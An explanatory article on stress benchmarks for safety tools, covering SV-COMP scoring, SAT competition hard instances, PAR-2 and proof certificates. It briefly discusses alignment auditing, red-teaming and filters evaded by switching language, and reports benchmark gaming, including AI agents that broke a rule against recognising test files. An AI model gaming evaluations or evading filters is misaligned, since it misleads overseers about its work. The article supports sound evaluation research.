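# Benchmarks built to break safety tools: SAT solving, verification competitions, red-teaming and AI alignment

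## What is a benchmark designed to break a tool?

In computing, a benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring a tool's results on them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word to the physical mark from which surveyors measured elevations. Engineers benchmark processors, databases and translation software, usually to compare products or to follow progress from year to year. Researchers in some fields also build benchmarks from cases on which they expect tools to fail, to learn where a tool stops working before anyone relies on it. That knowledge matters most for safety tools, which include programs for checking other programs and techniques for making an AI system behave as intended or for finding out whether it does.

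A set of test cases is only one part of a benchmark. *Sionna Bench* (2026), a benchmark for wireless communications, adopts a definition with three components: a comparison that someone wants to make, a sample of tasks, and a measure of performance. Its example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs used in a competition between image-recognition programs. The photographs supplied only the task sample, and the competition added the comparison and the measure.

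### A checker for crashes

Suppose an aircraft maker has written a program that moves the flaps and wants to know whether the program can ever crash, for instance by dividing by zero. The company buys a checker, a second program that reads the first and reports either "can crash" or "cannot crash".

An instance is a program that testers give to the checker. Its ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the tools under test. In the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), an annual contest between such checkers, each task likewise consists of a program, a property to verify and the expected result (Beyer and Strejček 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). Expected results can be wrong. Black and Walia (2020), in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, examined the output of two checkers on Juliet, a suite of test programs with a list of its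 known errors, and found thousands of mistakes in the list.

A checker is sound if it never reports "cannot crash" about a program that can. A false alarm is the opposite mistake, a reported fault that does not exist. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée, a checker for C programs, proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors. It analyzed the 132,000 lines of code in 80 minutes. One of the project's small sample programs sets a flag (a yes/no variable) to record whether a number X is zero, and later divides 1 by X only if the flag is off, so it cannot crash. A cruder checker that does not track the link between the flag and X would raise a false alarm about a possible division by zero. Astrée tracks the link and gives no warning.

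Results by Church, Gödel and Turing in the 1930s imply that no mechanical method can always answer correctly whether a program may go wrong at run time. Every checker therefore fails on some programs, so a perfect score always depends partly on which programs were chosen. A checker's builders can only choose how it fails. Astrée's builders chose to flag every possible error and accept some false alarms. At a rate of one false alarm per hundred operations, a program with 100,000 operations produces 1,000 false warnings that somebody has to read.

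Organisations define "sound" differently. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) calls a tool sound if it raises no false alarms, and "complete" if it misses no violations. *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires every finding to be correct, whether it reports a flaw or the absence of one, but allows a tool to give no finding for some places in the code. Here, "sound" has the meaning used by Astrée's builders, that the tool never misses a possible error.

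### Three kinds of failure

A checker can give a wrong answer with no indication that it might be wrong, fail to answer within the time limit, or work only under favourable conditions that the people who rely on it may not know about.

Tools often fail to answer, and competitions have a category for this. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* uses the result "unknown" when a tool cannot decide, crashes, or runs out of time or memory. In the 2026 edition, each run had a limit of 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory.

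Success that depends on favourable conditions is harder to notice, because the score looks like any other. SV-COMP disqualified a verifier named Deagle from several categories because it used names inside the test programs, such as variable names, to recognise groups of tasks and adjust its settings for each. Its answers may all have been right, but a company's own flight software will not contain those names, so the score is a poor guide to how the tool would do there. Favourable conditions are less of a problem when a tool's builders state them. Astrée does not handle programs that request memory as they run, or programs in which a function calls itself, but its project page lists both limits near the top, so a customer can stay within them. When the favourable conditions no longer hold, a tool that depended on them will give either no answer or a wrong one, and the difference matters a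 great deal.

For a safety tool, the confident wrong answer is the worst of these, because an engineer who reads a false "cannot crash" stops looking for faults. The company may then be worse off than if it had never bought the checker, since it has dropped precautions it would otherwise have kept. An engineer who gets no answer knows the question is still open, and can test the program by hand, simplify it or keep the aircraft on the ground. Each false alarm does less damage than a wrong assurance, but SEI warns that too many soon lead users to ignore a tool's results, including the true warnings.

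SV-COMP's scoring puts numbers on this ordering. According to Beyer and Strejček, a correct proof that a program satisfies its property earns 2 points and a correctly found violation earns 1, while a false alarm loses 16 and a wrong proof loses 32. Giving no answer scores 0. Suppose a verifier's builders think that "cannot crash" is right with probability *p*. The expected score for that answer is 2*p* − 32(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold for "can crash" is the same, because its expected score is *p* − 16(1 − *p*). Below that threshold, a tool scores better on average by giving no answer. Whether sixteen correct proofs make up for one wrong one in flight software is open to argument, and NIST's criteria are stricter, since a single incorrect finding disqualifies the tool.

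### Showcase and stress benchmarks

A stress benchmark is a set of cases chosen or built to expose where a tool fails, whereas the cases in a showcase benchmark suit the tool, by design or by accident.

Suppose two checkers, A and B, both solve all 100 programs in an easy benchmark, where no program has more than five flags. The scores are accurate, but they don't help a buyer choose between the checkers. A tester then writes programs with 10 flags, 20 flags, 30 flags and so on, keeping everything else the same. Checker A solves every program with up to 40 flags and none with more, while checker B's limit is 60. The buyer can now compare these limits with the number of flags in the company's own software.

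The gap is also larger than it looks, because a program with *n* flags has 2ⁿ combinations of settings. A checker that tried them one at a time would have about a million times as much work at 60 flags as at 40. Better code rarely makes a checker a million times faster, so B probably uses a different method. The buyer should also ask what each checker does past its limit, which the numbers 40 and 60 don't show. If A runs out of time at size 50, it has a known range. If it instead reports "cannot crash" about a program that can, nobody should use it near size 40 without a second check.

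A benchmark's cases have to span the range of difficulty in which tools go from success to failure. If the tester had started at 70 flags, both checkers would have scored zero, and the benchmark would have distinguished them no better than the easy one did. A benchmark also tests only the features that vary across its cases, so checker B may handle 60 flags and still fail on a short program that calls itself. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument, whose design determines what it can detect and what it misses. It writes a method's score as S(F; B, Π, T, C), where F is the method, B the construction of the benchmark, Π the evaluation protocol, T the tuning procedure and C the resources allowed. A score reported only as "100 out of 100" omits B, Π, T and C.

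Researchers can produce a showcase without cheating. Scherer (2026), in *How to benchmark*, a guide for programming-language researchers, points out that people who know which part of a system they have optimised can bias the choice of tests without meaning to. Scherer advises including workloads on which one's own tool is expected to lose, and calls it dishonest to leave them out. Including them also helps reveal mistakes. A researcher may have built the competing program with the wrong settings, which makes it artificially slow. If the competitor was expected to lose every test, the result looks normal and the mistake gets published.

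### Hooker's argument against races

Better cases would not solve a problem that Hooker (1995) described in *Testing Heuristics*, a paper about research on algorithms. In the usual study of the time, as Hooker described it, a researcher tested a new algorithm against known ones on a standard set of problems and published if it won. Hooker objected that "competitive testing tells us which algorithm is faster but not why." Each algorithm includes every improvement its developers could think of, so two competitors differ in many ways at once, and nobody can tell which difference decided the result. Hooker compares this with structural engineering. If engineers learned only from contests between complete bridges, they could run only a few experiments a year and would learn little they could use. They rely instead, at least in part, on laboratory tests of materials.

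Hooker also doubted that the races were fair. It is easy to correct for differences between computers, but not for differences in programming skill and tuning effort. A new method may have to compete with a commercial program developed over decades. Hooker cites a suggestion that interior point methods, a major family of optimisation techniques, might have looked too unpromising to pursue if they had appeared a couple of years later.

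Hooker's point about where test problems come from applies most directly to showcase benchmarks. Problems are typically first published in papers that introduce a new algorithm, and those papers get published because the algorithm did well on most of the problems in them. So problems that existing algorithms can already solve are more likely to become standard. An algorithm with different strengths then does badly on the standard set, and its inventors are less likely to publish it. In Hooker's words, "the tail wags the dog as problems begin to design algorithms." This can happen without bad faith, and Hooker took care not to accuse anyone.

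Hooker wanted controlled experiments instead of races. His worked example comes from the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every formula in a list true. Many solvers pick a variable, try it as true and then as false, simplify the formulas and repeat, and their speed seemed to depend on the rule for picking the variable. To find out why some rules work better, Hooker and a colleague wrote plain programs that isolated the effect of the rule, and used them to test two explanations. The first was that good rules lead to subproblems that are likely to be satisfiable, but its predictions failed. The experiments agreed with the predictions of the second, that good rules simplify the subproblems as much as possible. The programs were slower than some already published, so the study would have counted as no contribution if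 judged as a race.

Test problems should therefore be deliberately unlike real ones. The experimenter lists the factors that might matter, such as size or density, generates a batch of problems for each combination of values, and measures the effect of one factor while holding the others fixed. The series of programs with more and more flags is a simple version of this, so we can learn more from it than from a collection of assorted hard programs. The series doesn't explain why checker B gets further, though. To learn that, someone would have to switch off parts of B and run the series again.

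Much of computing research still relies on comparing how well methods perform. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) surveyed papers on reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, from a leading conference in 2022. Of the papers with experiments, 91% compared performance, but only about 35% of all the papers surveyed ran experiments on how an algorithm works. The comparisons often don't settle which algorithm performs best. When Jordan, White and colleagues tested eight algorithms in fourteen environments, they needed about 100 runs of each algorithm in each environment to get reliable error bars for scores that weighted every environment equally. Highly cited papers often report one, three or five runs.

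Competition organisers reasonably reply that the alternative is usually worse in practice. In an interview by Huisman (2024), in *Competitions of Research Tools*, three of them argue that without competitions the only comparisons would be those that developers publish about their own tools, which are often biased by their choice of test problems and of settings for each program. In a competition, a jury or organising team sets the rules and the problems, and the developers usually decide how to run their own tool. The field also gets shared collections of problems (SV-COMP used 36,402 tasks in C in 2026), common file formats and, by the developers' own account, better code. Participants can inspect the results and challenge a task that they think is wrong. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) describes benchmarks as very valuable for choosing an algorithm for practical use, but repeats Hooker's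 worry that contests produce algorithms fitted to the contest problems.

Hooker conceded much of this in 1995. He praised the DIMACS challenges, an early series of algorithm contests, for encouraging responsible testing, and accepted benchmarks as the right way to evaluate finished products. An aircraft maker choosing a checker needs to know which one wins and whether it is ever wrong, while the people who build checkers need to know why. A competition can partly meet both needs if it publishes its results case by case, on problems that vary in known ways.

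### Alignment techniques as the tools under test

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system behave as intended, or for checking whether it does. There are four main kinds, with some overlap:

- Training methods change the model itself, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.
- Auditing tools help investigators discover unwanted behaviour or goals in a model that already exists.
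- Interpretability methods examine a model's internal computations to work out how it arrives at its outputs.
- Safeguards surround a model in use, for example filters that block dangerous requests or monitors that track its actions.

AI safety tools can fail in the same three ways. An auditing method that finds no hidden goal in a model that has one is wrong in the same way as a checker that passes a faulty flight program. An interpretability method may produce nothing readable on a large model, which is a failure to answer. A filter that blocks a dangerous request in English but lets the same request through in another language works only under favourable conditions.

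Ground truth is much harder to get for an AI auditor than for the crash checker. Whether a program can crash is a precise question, and an engineer can often answer it by hand for a small program. Nobody has a list of a large AI model's goals to check an auditor's report against, unless the testers put a goal there themselves. Another approach is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* classes it as a qualitative benchmark, meaning one in which humans take part in the evaluation. A red team can show that a safeguard can fail by getting a forbidden answer out of the model, but if it gets none, it has shown only that its own attempts did not work.

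## How does SAT solving find problems its solvers cannot handle?

Hooker's worked example came from the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and researchers in that field have collected and manufactured hard test problems since the early 1990s. In the standard form of SAT, each formula in the list is a clause, which joins variables or negated variables with "or" and is true if at least one of its parts is true. A solver has to find values that make every clause true, or establish that none exist. Take this list:

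- *x* or *y*
- not-*x* or *z*
- not-*y* or not-*z*

If *x* is true, then *z* must be true and *y* must be false. These values make all three clauses true, so the list is satisfiable. Adding the clauses "not-*x* or *y*" and "*x* or not-*y*" forces *x* and *y* to have the same value. No choice of values then makes all five clauses true, so the list is unsatisfiable.

Many practical questions translate into this form. To check a redesigned chip, an engineer can build a list of clauses that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the old and new circuits disagree. If the clauses are unsatisfiable, the two circuits are equivalent. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A CDCL solver guesses a variable's value, follows the consequences and, on reaching a contradiction, adds a new clause that rules out the guesses responsible. Competitions check solvers' answers with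 separate programs, so solvers usually fail by running out of time, and researchers who want hard instances mostly look for problems that take too long.

### Random formulas near 4.26 clauses per variable

Random generation is the easiest source of problems. In random 3-SAT, a program builds each clause by picking three variables at random and negating each with probability one half. Each clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. That average drops below one when *m*/*n* passes ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. In practice, formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable earlier, near 4.26 clauses per variable, because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average.

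*Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) found that the hard cases of several problems, including graph colouring, cluster around a boundary like this one. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) showed the same for random 3-SAT. Their search program needed by far the most steps at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where roughly half the formulas had a solution. Formulas with far fewer clauses have so many solutions that a solver soon finds one, while in formulas with far more, almost any set of guesses quickly leads to a contradiction. Near the boundary, a solver can make many guesses before a contradiction shows that an early one was wrong.

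Testers can set the difficulty of this family's formulas by choosing the ratio and the number of variables. The SAT Competition, a contest between solvers whose present series began in 2002, did this for years. For its 2009 edition, it generated 3-SAT formulas at a ratio of 4.26 with 360 to 560 variables for solvers that can prove a formula unsatisfiable. For solvers that only look for solutions, it used a ratio of 4.2 and 2,000 to 18,000 variables. Those solvers handled practically all of the larger formulas in the first stage, so the organisers added formulas with up to 26,000 variables for the second.

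Random formulas don't come with a known answer, so the organisers ran a solver that had won in 2007, marked the formulas it solved as satisfiable, and labelled the rest "unknown (probably UNSAT)". Researchers also look for hard formulas at clause-to-variable ratios other than 4.26. *Generating Difficult CNF Instances in Unexplored Constrainedness Regions*, by Escamocher, O'Sullivan and Prestwich, describes a generator that controls how the clauses overlap, to produce formulas that are easy to build and hard to solve.

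### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

Other hard formulas come from mathematics, where a theorem supplies the answer. Eleven pigeons cannot fit into ten holes if each hole takes only one. To write this as a SAT problem, let the variable *x*(*p*, *h*) be true if pigeon *p* sits in hole *h*. There are 11 × 10 = 110 such variables, and two sorts of clause:

- Every pigeon has a hole. For each pigeon *p*, one clause: *x*(*p*, 1) or *x*(*p*, 2) or … or *x*(*p*, 10). This makes 11 clauses.
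- No two pigeons share a hole. For each hole *h* and each pair of pigeons *p* and *q*, one clause: not-*x*(*p*, *h*) or not-*x*(*q*, *h*). There are 55 pairs and 10 holes, which makes 550 clauses.

The formula has 561 clauses and is unsatisfiable. A person can see this by counting, but a CDCL solver cannot count. It reasons with a single rule, resolution, which derives "A or B" from "A or *x*" and "B or not-*x*". Five uses of this rule are enough to derive a contradiction from the five clauses about *x*, *y* and *z* above. In 1985 Haken proved that the number of resolution steps needed to refute pigeonhole formulas grows exponentially with the number of holes, even with the best choice of steps. Every clause a CDCL solver learns comes from resolution steps, so the bound applies to all such solvers, however fast their code or good their guesses. Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential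 Time Refutation* that in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found refutation, with a machine-checked proof, of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time. Haken's bound still stands because it concerns resolution proofs, not algorithms in general.

A tool builder can learn much more from Haken's theorem than from losing a competition, because the theorem identifies the missing ability and so suggests what to add. One remedy is to reason with sums. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, each pigeon adds at least 1 to the number of filled places, for a total of at least 11, but each hole allows at most 1, for a total of at most 10. Solvers for pseudo-Boolean problems, which allow weighted sums of variables in place of clauses, can reason this way using a proof system called cutting planes. Cutting planes handles pigeonhole formulas in polynomial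 time, according to *Pseudo-Boolean Competition 2026* (Roussel, 2026).

Cutting planes can perform worse than resolution on other problems. The solver Sat4j entered that competition in two versions, one based on resolution and one on cutting planes. On the 492 problems of the main decision track, the cutting-planes version proved 151 unsatisfiable, against 143 for the resolution version, but found solutions to only 68, against 115. In total, it solved 219 problems, against 258. The pigeonhole test therefore correctly predicts the advantage of cutting planes on some unsatisfiable problems but does not reveal their disadvantage on satisfiable ones.

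Proof complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies how long proofs must be, has produced many formulas with known properties, including the pigeonhole formulas. Lauria, Elffers and colleagues collected such formulas in a generator, *CNFgen*, because most of them seemed to be little known among people who build solvers. Some of these formulas have short proofs and are extreme in another respect, so they can be used to test whether a solver finds a short proof when one exists.

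### Formulas from applications

Formulas from chip design, planning or software checking are far larger than hand-built ones, and often easier to solve. Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues compare two formulas from 2011 in *The International SAT Solver Competitions*. The largest application formula that any solver solved had 10 million variables and 32 million clauses. The smallest hand-built formula that no solver solved had 141 variables and 292 clauses. Size is a poor guide to difficulty because practical formulas have a structure that solvers can exploit, and hand-built ones can be designed to lack it.

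Application formulas are what users care about, but they make it hard to find out why a solver fails. Haanpää, Järvisalo and colleagues (2006) point out that they tend to be single large instances, with no smaller or larger versions to show how solving time grows. In their view, a good family of formulas has a setting that controls difficulty, produces similarly hard cases at the same setting, and is already challenging at small sizes. This is close to the controlled experiment that Hooker asked for, and random and pigeonhole formulas fit the description much better than formulas from a chip maker do.

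The best solver also depends on the type of formula. Järvisalo and colleagues report that in the early competitions, CDCL solvers with a full set of modern refinements dominated the application category. In the hand-built category, most of those refinements did not help, and the solver with the fastest brute-force search usually won. On random satisfiable formulas, CDCL solvers did rather badly and the best method was local search, which starts from a complete assignment and keeps changing values to repair false clauses. An overall ranking therefore depends on the proportion of each type that the organisers include.

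### The award for the smallest unsolved instance

The early SAT competitions invited people to submit problems designed to be hard for solvers. The SAT Competition's *Benchmark Submission Guidelines* (2003) describe a hand-made category for benchmarks "especially made to give a hard time to the solver", and offer an award for the smallest instance that no solver could solve. Contributors had to submit a proof of the right answer, for example a reference to the theorem behind the formula. The *Benchmark Submission Guidelines* (2009) still offer the award, in a category renamed "crafted".

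Rewarding the smallest instance was a good choice because anyone can defeat a solver with a big enough problem, which teaches us little. To win with a small formula, a contributor has to find a kind of reasoning that solvers lack. Because a proof was required, the correct answer was known in advance, so the organisers could score a problem that none of the tested tools could solve.

Ivor Spence, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, produced the smallest unsolved instances of both the 2007 and the 2009 competitions with a generator called sgen. Its unsatisfiable formulas work like a disguised pigeonhole problem. Sgen divides 4*g* + 1 variables into *g* groups, one with five variables and the rest with four. For every three variables in the same group, it adds a clause that prevents all three from being true, so at most two variables per group can be true, or 2*g* in total. It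 then shuffles the variables, divides them into groups again, and adds clauses that prevent any three in a group from all being false. At least two variables in each group of four must then be true, and at least three in the group of five, or 2*g* + 1 in total. This is one more than the first set of clauses allows, and because of the shuffling a solver cannot find the conflict in any small part of the formula.

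With *g* = 35, this recipe gives 141 variables and 292 clauses. The smallest unsolved formula of 2011 was exactly that size, so it very probably came from the same recipe. By then, Spence and Van Gelder had used the mathematics of combinatorial designs to look for further constructions (*Zero-One Designs Produce Small Hard SAT Instances*, 2010).

### Every team brings twenty instances

An award attracts people who enjoy designing problems that defeat solvers, but a competition also needs a steady supply of new problems that nobody has tuned a solver for. The 2026 tracks no longer include a crafted category. Since 2017 the organisers have required entrants to contribute problems, under a rule called "Bring Your Own Benchmarks". The current version, set out in the SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, requires each main-track team to submit 20 instances that have not appeared in earlier competitions.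 At least 10 of them must be hard enough that the older solver MiniSat cannot finish within a minute, but easy enough that the team's own solver can finish within an hour.

Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021) say in *SAT Competition 2020* that the rule ensures the competition can use instances most developers have not seen. They note that one track of the 2020 edition had almost no restrictions, so an entrant could in principle have submitted a table of stored answers, and the organisers scored that track only on new instances. After the competition, the instances become public and serve as test problems for the next generation of solvers.

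The limits on difficulty prevent teams from meeting their obligation with trivial formulas, or with only formulas that no solver will ever finish, which would use computing time without showing which solvers are better. But the upper limit refers to the team's own solver, so that solver can handle at least half of the formulas the team submits. A team that wants to win will choose formulas on which its solver does well and its rivals' solvers do badly. In the terms used earlier, each team submits a small showcase, which may serve as a stress benchmark for everyone else. The combined set is fair only to the extent that these biases cancel out.

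Organisers cap the number of instances from each contributor so that no one has too much influence on the results. Froleyks and colleagues report that 27 people submitted 1,260 instances in 2020, and one of them sent 393. The organisers removed every instance that MiniSat solved within ten minutes, then drew at most 14 per contributor, half satisfiable and half unsatisfiable where possible. The cap cut the largest contributor's share of the new problems to under 5%, from the 31% a proportional draw would have given. In 2009 the limit was 10% per source. The organisers noticed that half of Spence's new generator was identical to the 2007 version, so they counted its old and new instances as one source and removed all 14 of the old ones.

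Capping the number of instances per participant limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to submit favourable ones. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit of 20 instances per participant in a main track of 400. The winner scored 2,264.73 and the runner-up 2,423.38. Scores are average times in seconds, with an unsolved instance counted as 10,000. If one solver takes 1,000 seconds on an instance that the other never solves, their scores on it differ by 9,000. About seven such instances would account for the whole margin of victory. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2025, and the runner-up could have submitted favourable instances too, but a narrow win is weak evidence of which solver is better.

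### How organisers decide what is easy

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition has a stricter version of the same safeguards. According to its *Benchmarks selection* (2026), no submitter may supply more than 5% of the instances used, so that nobody has too much influence on the results. The organisers also group similar instances into domains and draw the same number from each where they can. In 2026 one contributor sent 2,289 of the 2,503 new instances, but the draw by domain kept that contributor's share within the 5% limit. According to *Benchmarks selection* (2025), the limit did take effect that year in one small track, where the organisers could use only three of the new instances.

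In 2026 the organisers also limited easy instances to 20% of the selection in the two main tracks, because solvers had finished many of the 2025 problems almost immediately. Difficulty depends on the solver, so they counted an instance as easy if every solver in a reference set finished it within 60 seconds. The set has three places for the solvers that together solved the most problems the year before, and two for the lowest-ranked general-purpose solvers. Of the available problems, 35.5% were easy in the decision track and 15.4% in the optimisation track, so only the decision track needed correcting. The organisers added the new 2026 instances without checking their difficulty.

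In the decision track, the cutting-planes version of Sat4j came last among the general-purpose solvers in the reference set, yet it solved nine instances that neither of the two strongest contributors had solved. An organiser who dropped it for ranking last would have lost the only evidence in that group that those nine instances were solvable.

TPTP, a library of problems for automated theorem provers, rates each problem by the share of current state-of-the-art provers that fail on it, from 0 if all succeed to 1 if none does. Its maintainers recalculate the ratings as provers improve. A scale is more useful than a yes-or-no label for choosing problems in the range where tools begin to fail. But both the scale and the label measure difficulty against current tools. If all those tools share a weakness, as CDCL solvers do on pigeonhole formulas, a problem can get the maximum rating and still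 be easy for a program that reasons differently.

### The PAR-2 score

The SAT Competition ranks solvers by a score called PAR-2, short for penalised average runtime. A solved instance counts as the number of seconds the solver took, an unsolved one as twice the time limit, and the lowest score wins. With the main track's limit of 5,000 seconds, each unsolved instance costs 10,000. Suppose two solvers run on 400 instances:

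| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Instances solved | 300 | 310 |
| Average time per solved instance | 500 s | 1,000 s |
| Time on solved instances | 150,000 | 310,000 |
| Penalty for unsolved instances | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| PAR-2 score (total) | 1,150,000 | 1,210,000 |

Solver A wins although it solves ten fewer instances. Solver B's extra solutions save it 100,000 penalty points, but its longer running times add 160,000. It would have to cut its average time to about 806 seconds to tie.

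In real competitions, a solver can solve more problems than another and still rank below it. In the optimisation track of the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, which Roussel reports in full, a solver that solved 348 problems came second and one that solved 354 came sixth. With a limit of one hour, their scores imply average times of about 150 and 700 seconds respectively. In the 2025 SAT Competition, the third-placed parallel solver on satisfiable instances solved 172, one more than the winner.

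Whether A deserves to win depends on the user. Someone who runs thousands of routine checks a day wants speed, while someone with a week to verify one chip wants the solver most likely to finish. The organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition took the second kind of user as standard, and so considered the best solver to be the one that solves the most instances. In 2011 the competition still ranked solvers by the number of instances solved and used time only to break ties, and B would win under that rule.

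Either total is too coarse for finding a tool's limits. PAR-2 gives the same penalty to a solver that needed one more second and one that would have needed a century, and it doesn't show whether the unsolved instances came from one family or from twenty. The case-by-case results are more informative. Roussel advises "don't take the rankings too seriously!" and compares each solver with a "virtual best solver", which takes the best result from any entrant on each instance. In the 2026 decision track, the virtual best solver solved 464 of 492 problems and the winner solved 399. Other entrants solved the remaining 65, so anyone who wants to improve the winner could start with those.

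### Solvers written by AI agents

The solver satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track of the 2026 competition, solving 276 instances, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes. Satsuma looks for symmetries in a formula, such as the interchangeable pigeons in the pigeonhole problem, so that the solver doesn't repeat the same work for cases that differ only in their labels. The group's own entry, Mallob, solved 301 instances in the cloud track, with 800 processor cores and 200 seconds per instance.

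By then AI had become a regular participant in the SAT Competition, which has separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers and excludes them from the regular prizes (*Competition Tracks*). AI agents can also build related tools. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an agent write a complete solver for an extension of SAT, with no human-written code, and found it competitive on standard benchmarks. An agent that can test a solver hundreds of times on known problems could easily produce one that works well on those problems and little else, so the solver's results on new problems matter more than usual.

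Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, tested this with two successive competitions. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers entered in 2024 and let AI agents rewrite them over 70 rounds, with the 2024 instances as the only feedback. The researchers then ran the rewritten solvers on the 2025 instances. The three best solved 347, 345 and 344, while the official 2025 winner solved 334 on the same computers. The gain carried over to the following year's problems, but it was 13 instances at most, and the team ran the comparison itself. The 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, was also an existing solver improved with language models. It won under competition conditions, on a set that included 184 newly submitted instances. Its lead came from satisfiable formulas, where it solved 173 and the runner-up solved 163. It did not reach the top three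 on unsatisfiable ones.

Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, took the opposite approach and used an AI agent to write narrow solvers. They sorted 31,809 competition formulas into 189 families by origin. The agent saw 80% of the formulas in each family and wrote a solver for that family, at an average cost of $37. On the remaining 20%, the specialised solvers beat the best of four past competition winners in 121 of the 189 families. The typical improvement in PAR-2 score was fivefold, including the time to check the answers. One of these solvers recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves by counting that the rooks cannot fit. The same kind of argument works for pigeonhole formulas, which have no short resolution proofs.

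Green and colleagues also say that a solver assembled from over a hundred prototype specialists won "the SAT track" in 2026. Since satsuma-iter+kissat won overall, they probably mean the ranking on satisfiable instances or one of the AI sub-tracks.

The agents were told not to recognise individual files by name or content. A similar shortcut got the verifier Deagle disqualified from parts of SV-COMP. An audit of every run found seven violations, and the researchers repeated those runs. In the median case, scores on seen and unseen formulas were nearly the same. But in one graph-colouring family, the held-out set contained the only formula whose variables had been renamed and clauses reordered. The agent had never seen a formula like it, and the specialist's score for the family was about 10,000 times worse than the baseline's. With that formula excluded, the specialist's score was 14 times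 better than the baseline's.

A harder test uses formulas from a different source. Green and colleagues trained specialist solvers on formulas from five working systems, then ran each system on new targets. With answers checked, only the two specialists for circuit checking beat their system's usual solver on the new targets. One of these two rejected half of the 16 new circuit pairs as unsupported, while the usual tool finished all of them. The specialist for CBMC, a checker for C programs, had been up to twice as fast as the baseline solvers on held-out formulas from the code library it was trained on. On 15 proofs from a different library, CBMC's usual setup finished all 15, while the specialist with checking finished 13 and took about nine times as long on those. Part of the slowdown comes from writing proofs, which the usual setup skips, but the specialist took more than twice as long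 even without checking.

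## How do solver and verifier competitions catch wrong answers?

Writing proofs slowed the specialist solvers that Green and colleagues tested, and competition rules deliberately impose this slowdown. When an engineer uses a solver to compare a redesigned chip with the old one, "unsatisfiable" means that the circuits are equivalent. If that answer is wrong, the company may manufacture a faulty chip. For the hardest problems, the competition organisers have no answer key that would catch such errors.

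### Proofs that no solution exists

The answer "satisfiable" is easy to check. The solver prints a value for every variable, and a short program tests whether those values make every clause true. The largest random formulas of the 2009 competition had 26,000 variables and about 109,000 clauses, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second.

"Unsatisfiable" means that no assignment satisfies the formula, and a formula with only 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, too many to check one by one. The solver therefore has to supply a proof. A CDCL solver produces one as it runs, because every clause it learns follows from earlier ones. In proof logging, the solver writes these clauses to a file in order, and a separate checker tests each one by assuming it is false and working out the consequences. If the checker reaches a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier ones.

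Take the unsatisfiable list from the start of the previous section:

- *x* or *y*
- not-*x* or *z*
- not-*y* or not-*z*
- not-*x* or *y*
- *x* or not-*y*

The log can begin with the single-variable clause "*x*". To test this clause, the checker assumes that *x* is false. The formula's first clause then forces *y* to be true and its last clause forces *y* to be false, so *x* must be true. With *x* true, the second clause makes *z* true and the fourth makes *y* true, which violates the third. This contradiction doesn't depend on any assumption, so the formula has no solution.

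Checking a proof doesn't require knowing why the solver tried *x*, so the checker can be a much simpler program than the solver, simple enough for researchers to prove it correct. Codel and colleagues report that entrants in the 2025 SAT Competition chose from three sets of verified checking tools. One set accepts pseudo-Boolean proofs, so a solver can justify the counting argument that eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only ten holes.

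The 2026 rules of the SAT Competition require a solution for every "satisfiable" answer in all tracks, and a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer in the main track. A single incorrect solution or proof disqualifies the solver from all awards, and the organisers mark it as disqualified on the results page. In the parallel and cloud tracks, which don't require proofs, a false "unsatisfiable" is detected only if someone has a solution to the same formula.

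The organisers also count an instance as unsolved if the checker runs out of time, even when the answer is right. In 2025 they allowed 5,000 seconds for solving and 45,000 for checking. According to Codel and colleagues, checking usually takes about as long as solving, so the checking limit is generous. Memory caused more trouble, and several runs crashed when they tried to use 20 gigabytes, some while reading huge formulas and others while checking long proofs.

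Certificates let the organisers include formulas whose answers nobody knows, which a stress benchmark needs. In the 2025 main track, 62 of the 400 instances had no known answer. Without certificates, the organisers would have had to leave these out or trust the solvers. However, a certificate covers only the formula. If the engineer made a mistake when translating the two circuits into clauses, the proof is still valid for the formula, but the formula doesn't describe the circuits correctly.

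### Witnesses from software verifiers

SV-COMP asks for similar evidence, called a witness. A violation witness describes a route to the error, for example by listing inputs and branches. A correctness witness states facts that hold at certain points in the program. Suppose a loop counts *i* up from 0 to 10 and uses it to look up entries in a list of eleven. The witness might state that *i* is never below 0 or above 10 at the lookup. A program called a validator then checks that this is true at the start and that each pass through the loop keeps it true. Finding such a statement is often the hard part of a proof, so a validator that receives one has less work than the verifier had.

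Requiring evidence also discourages guessing. In SV-COMP 2016, some verifiers that had not computed an answer returned one anyway after 850 or 880 seconds, shortly before the 900-second limit. Where the competition requires a witness (evidence for the answer), a correct answer now earns points only if at least one validator confirms the witness.

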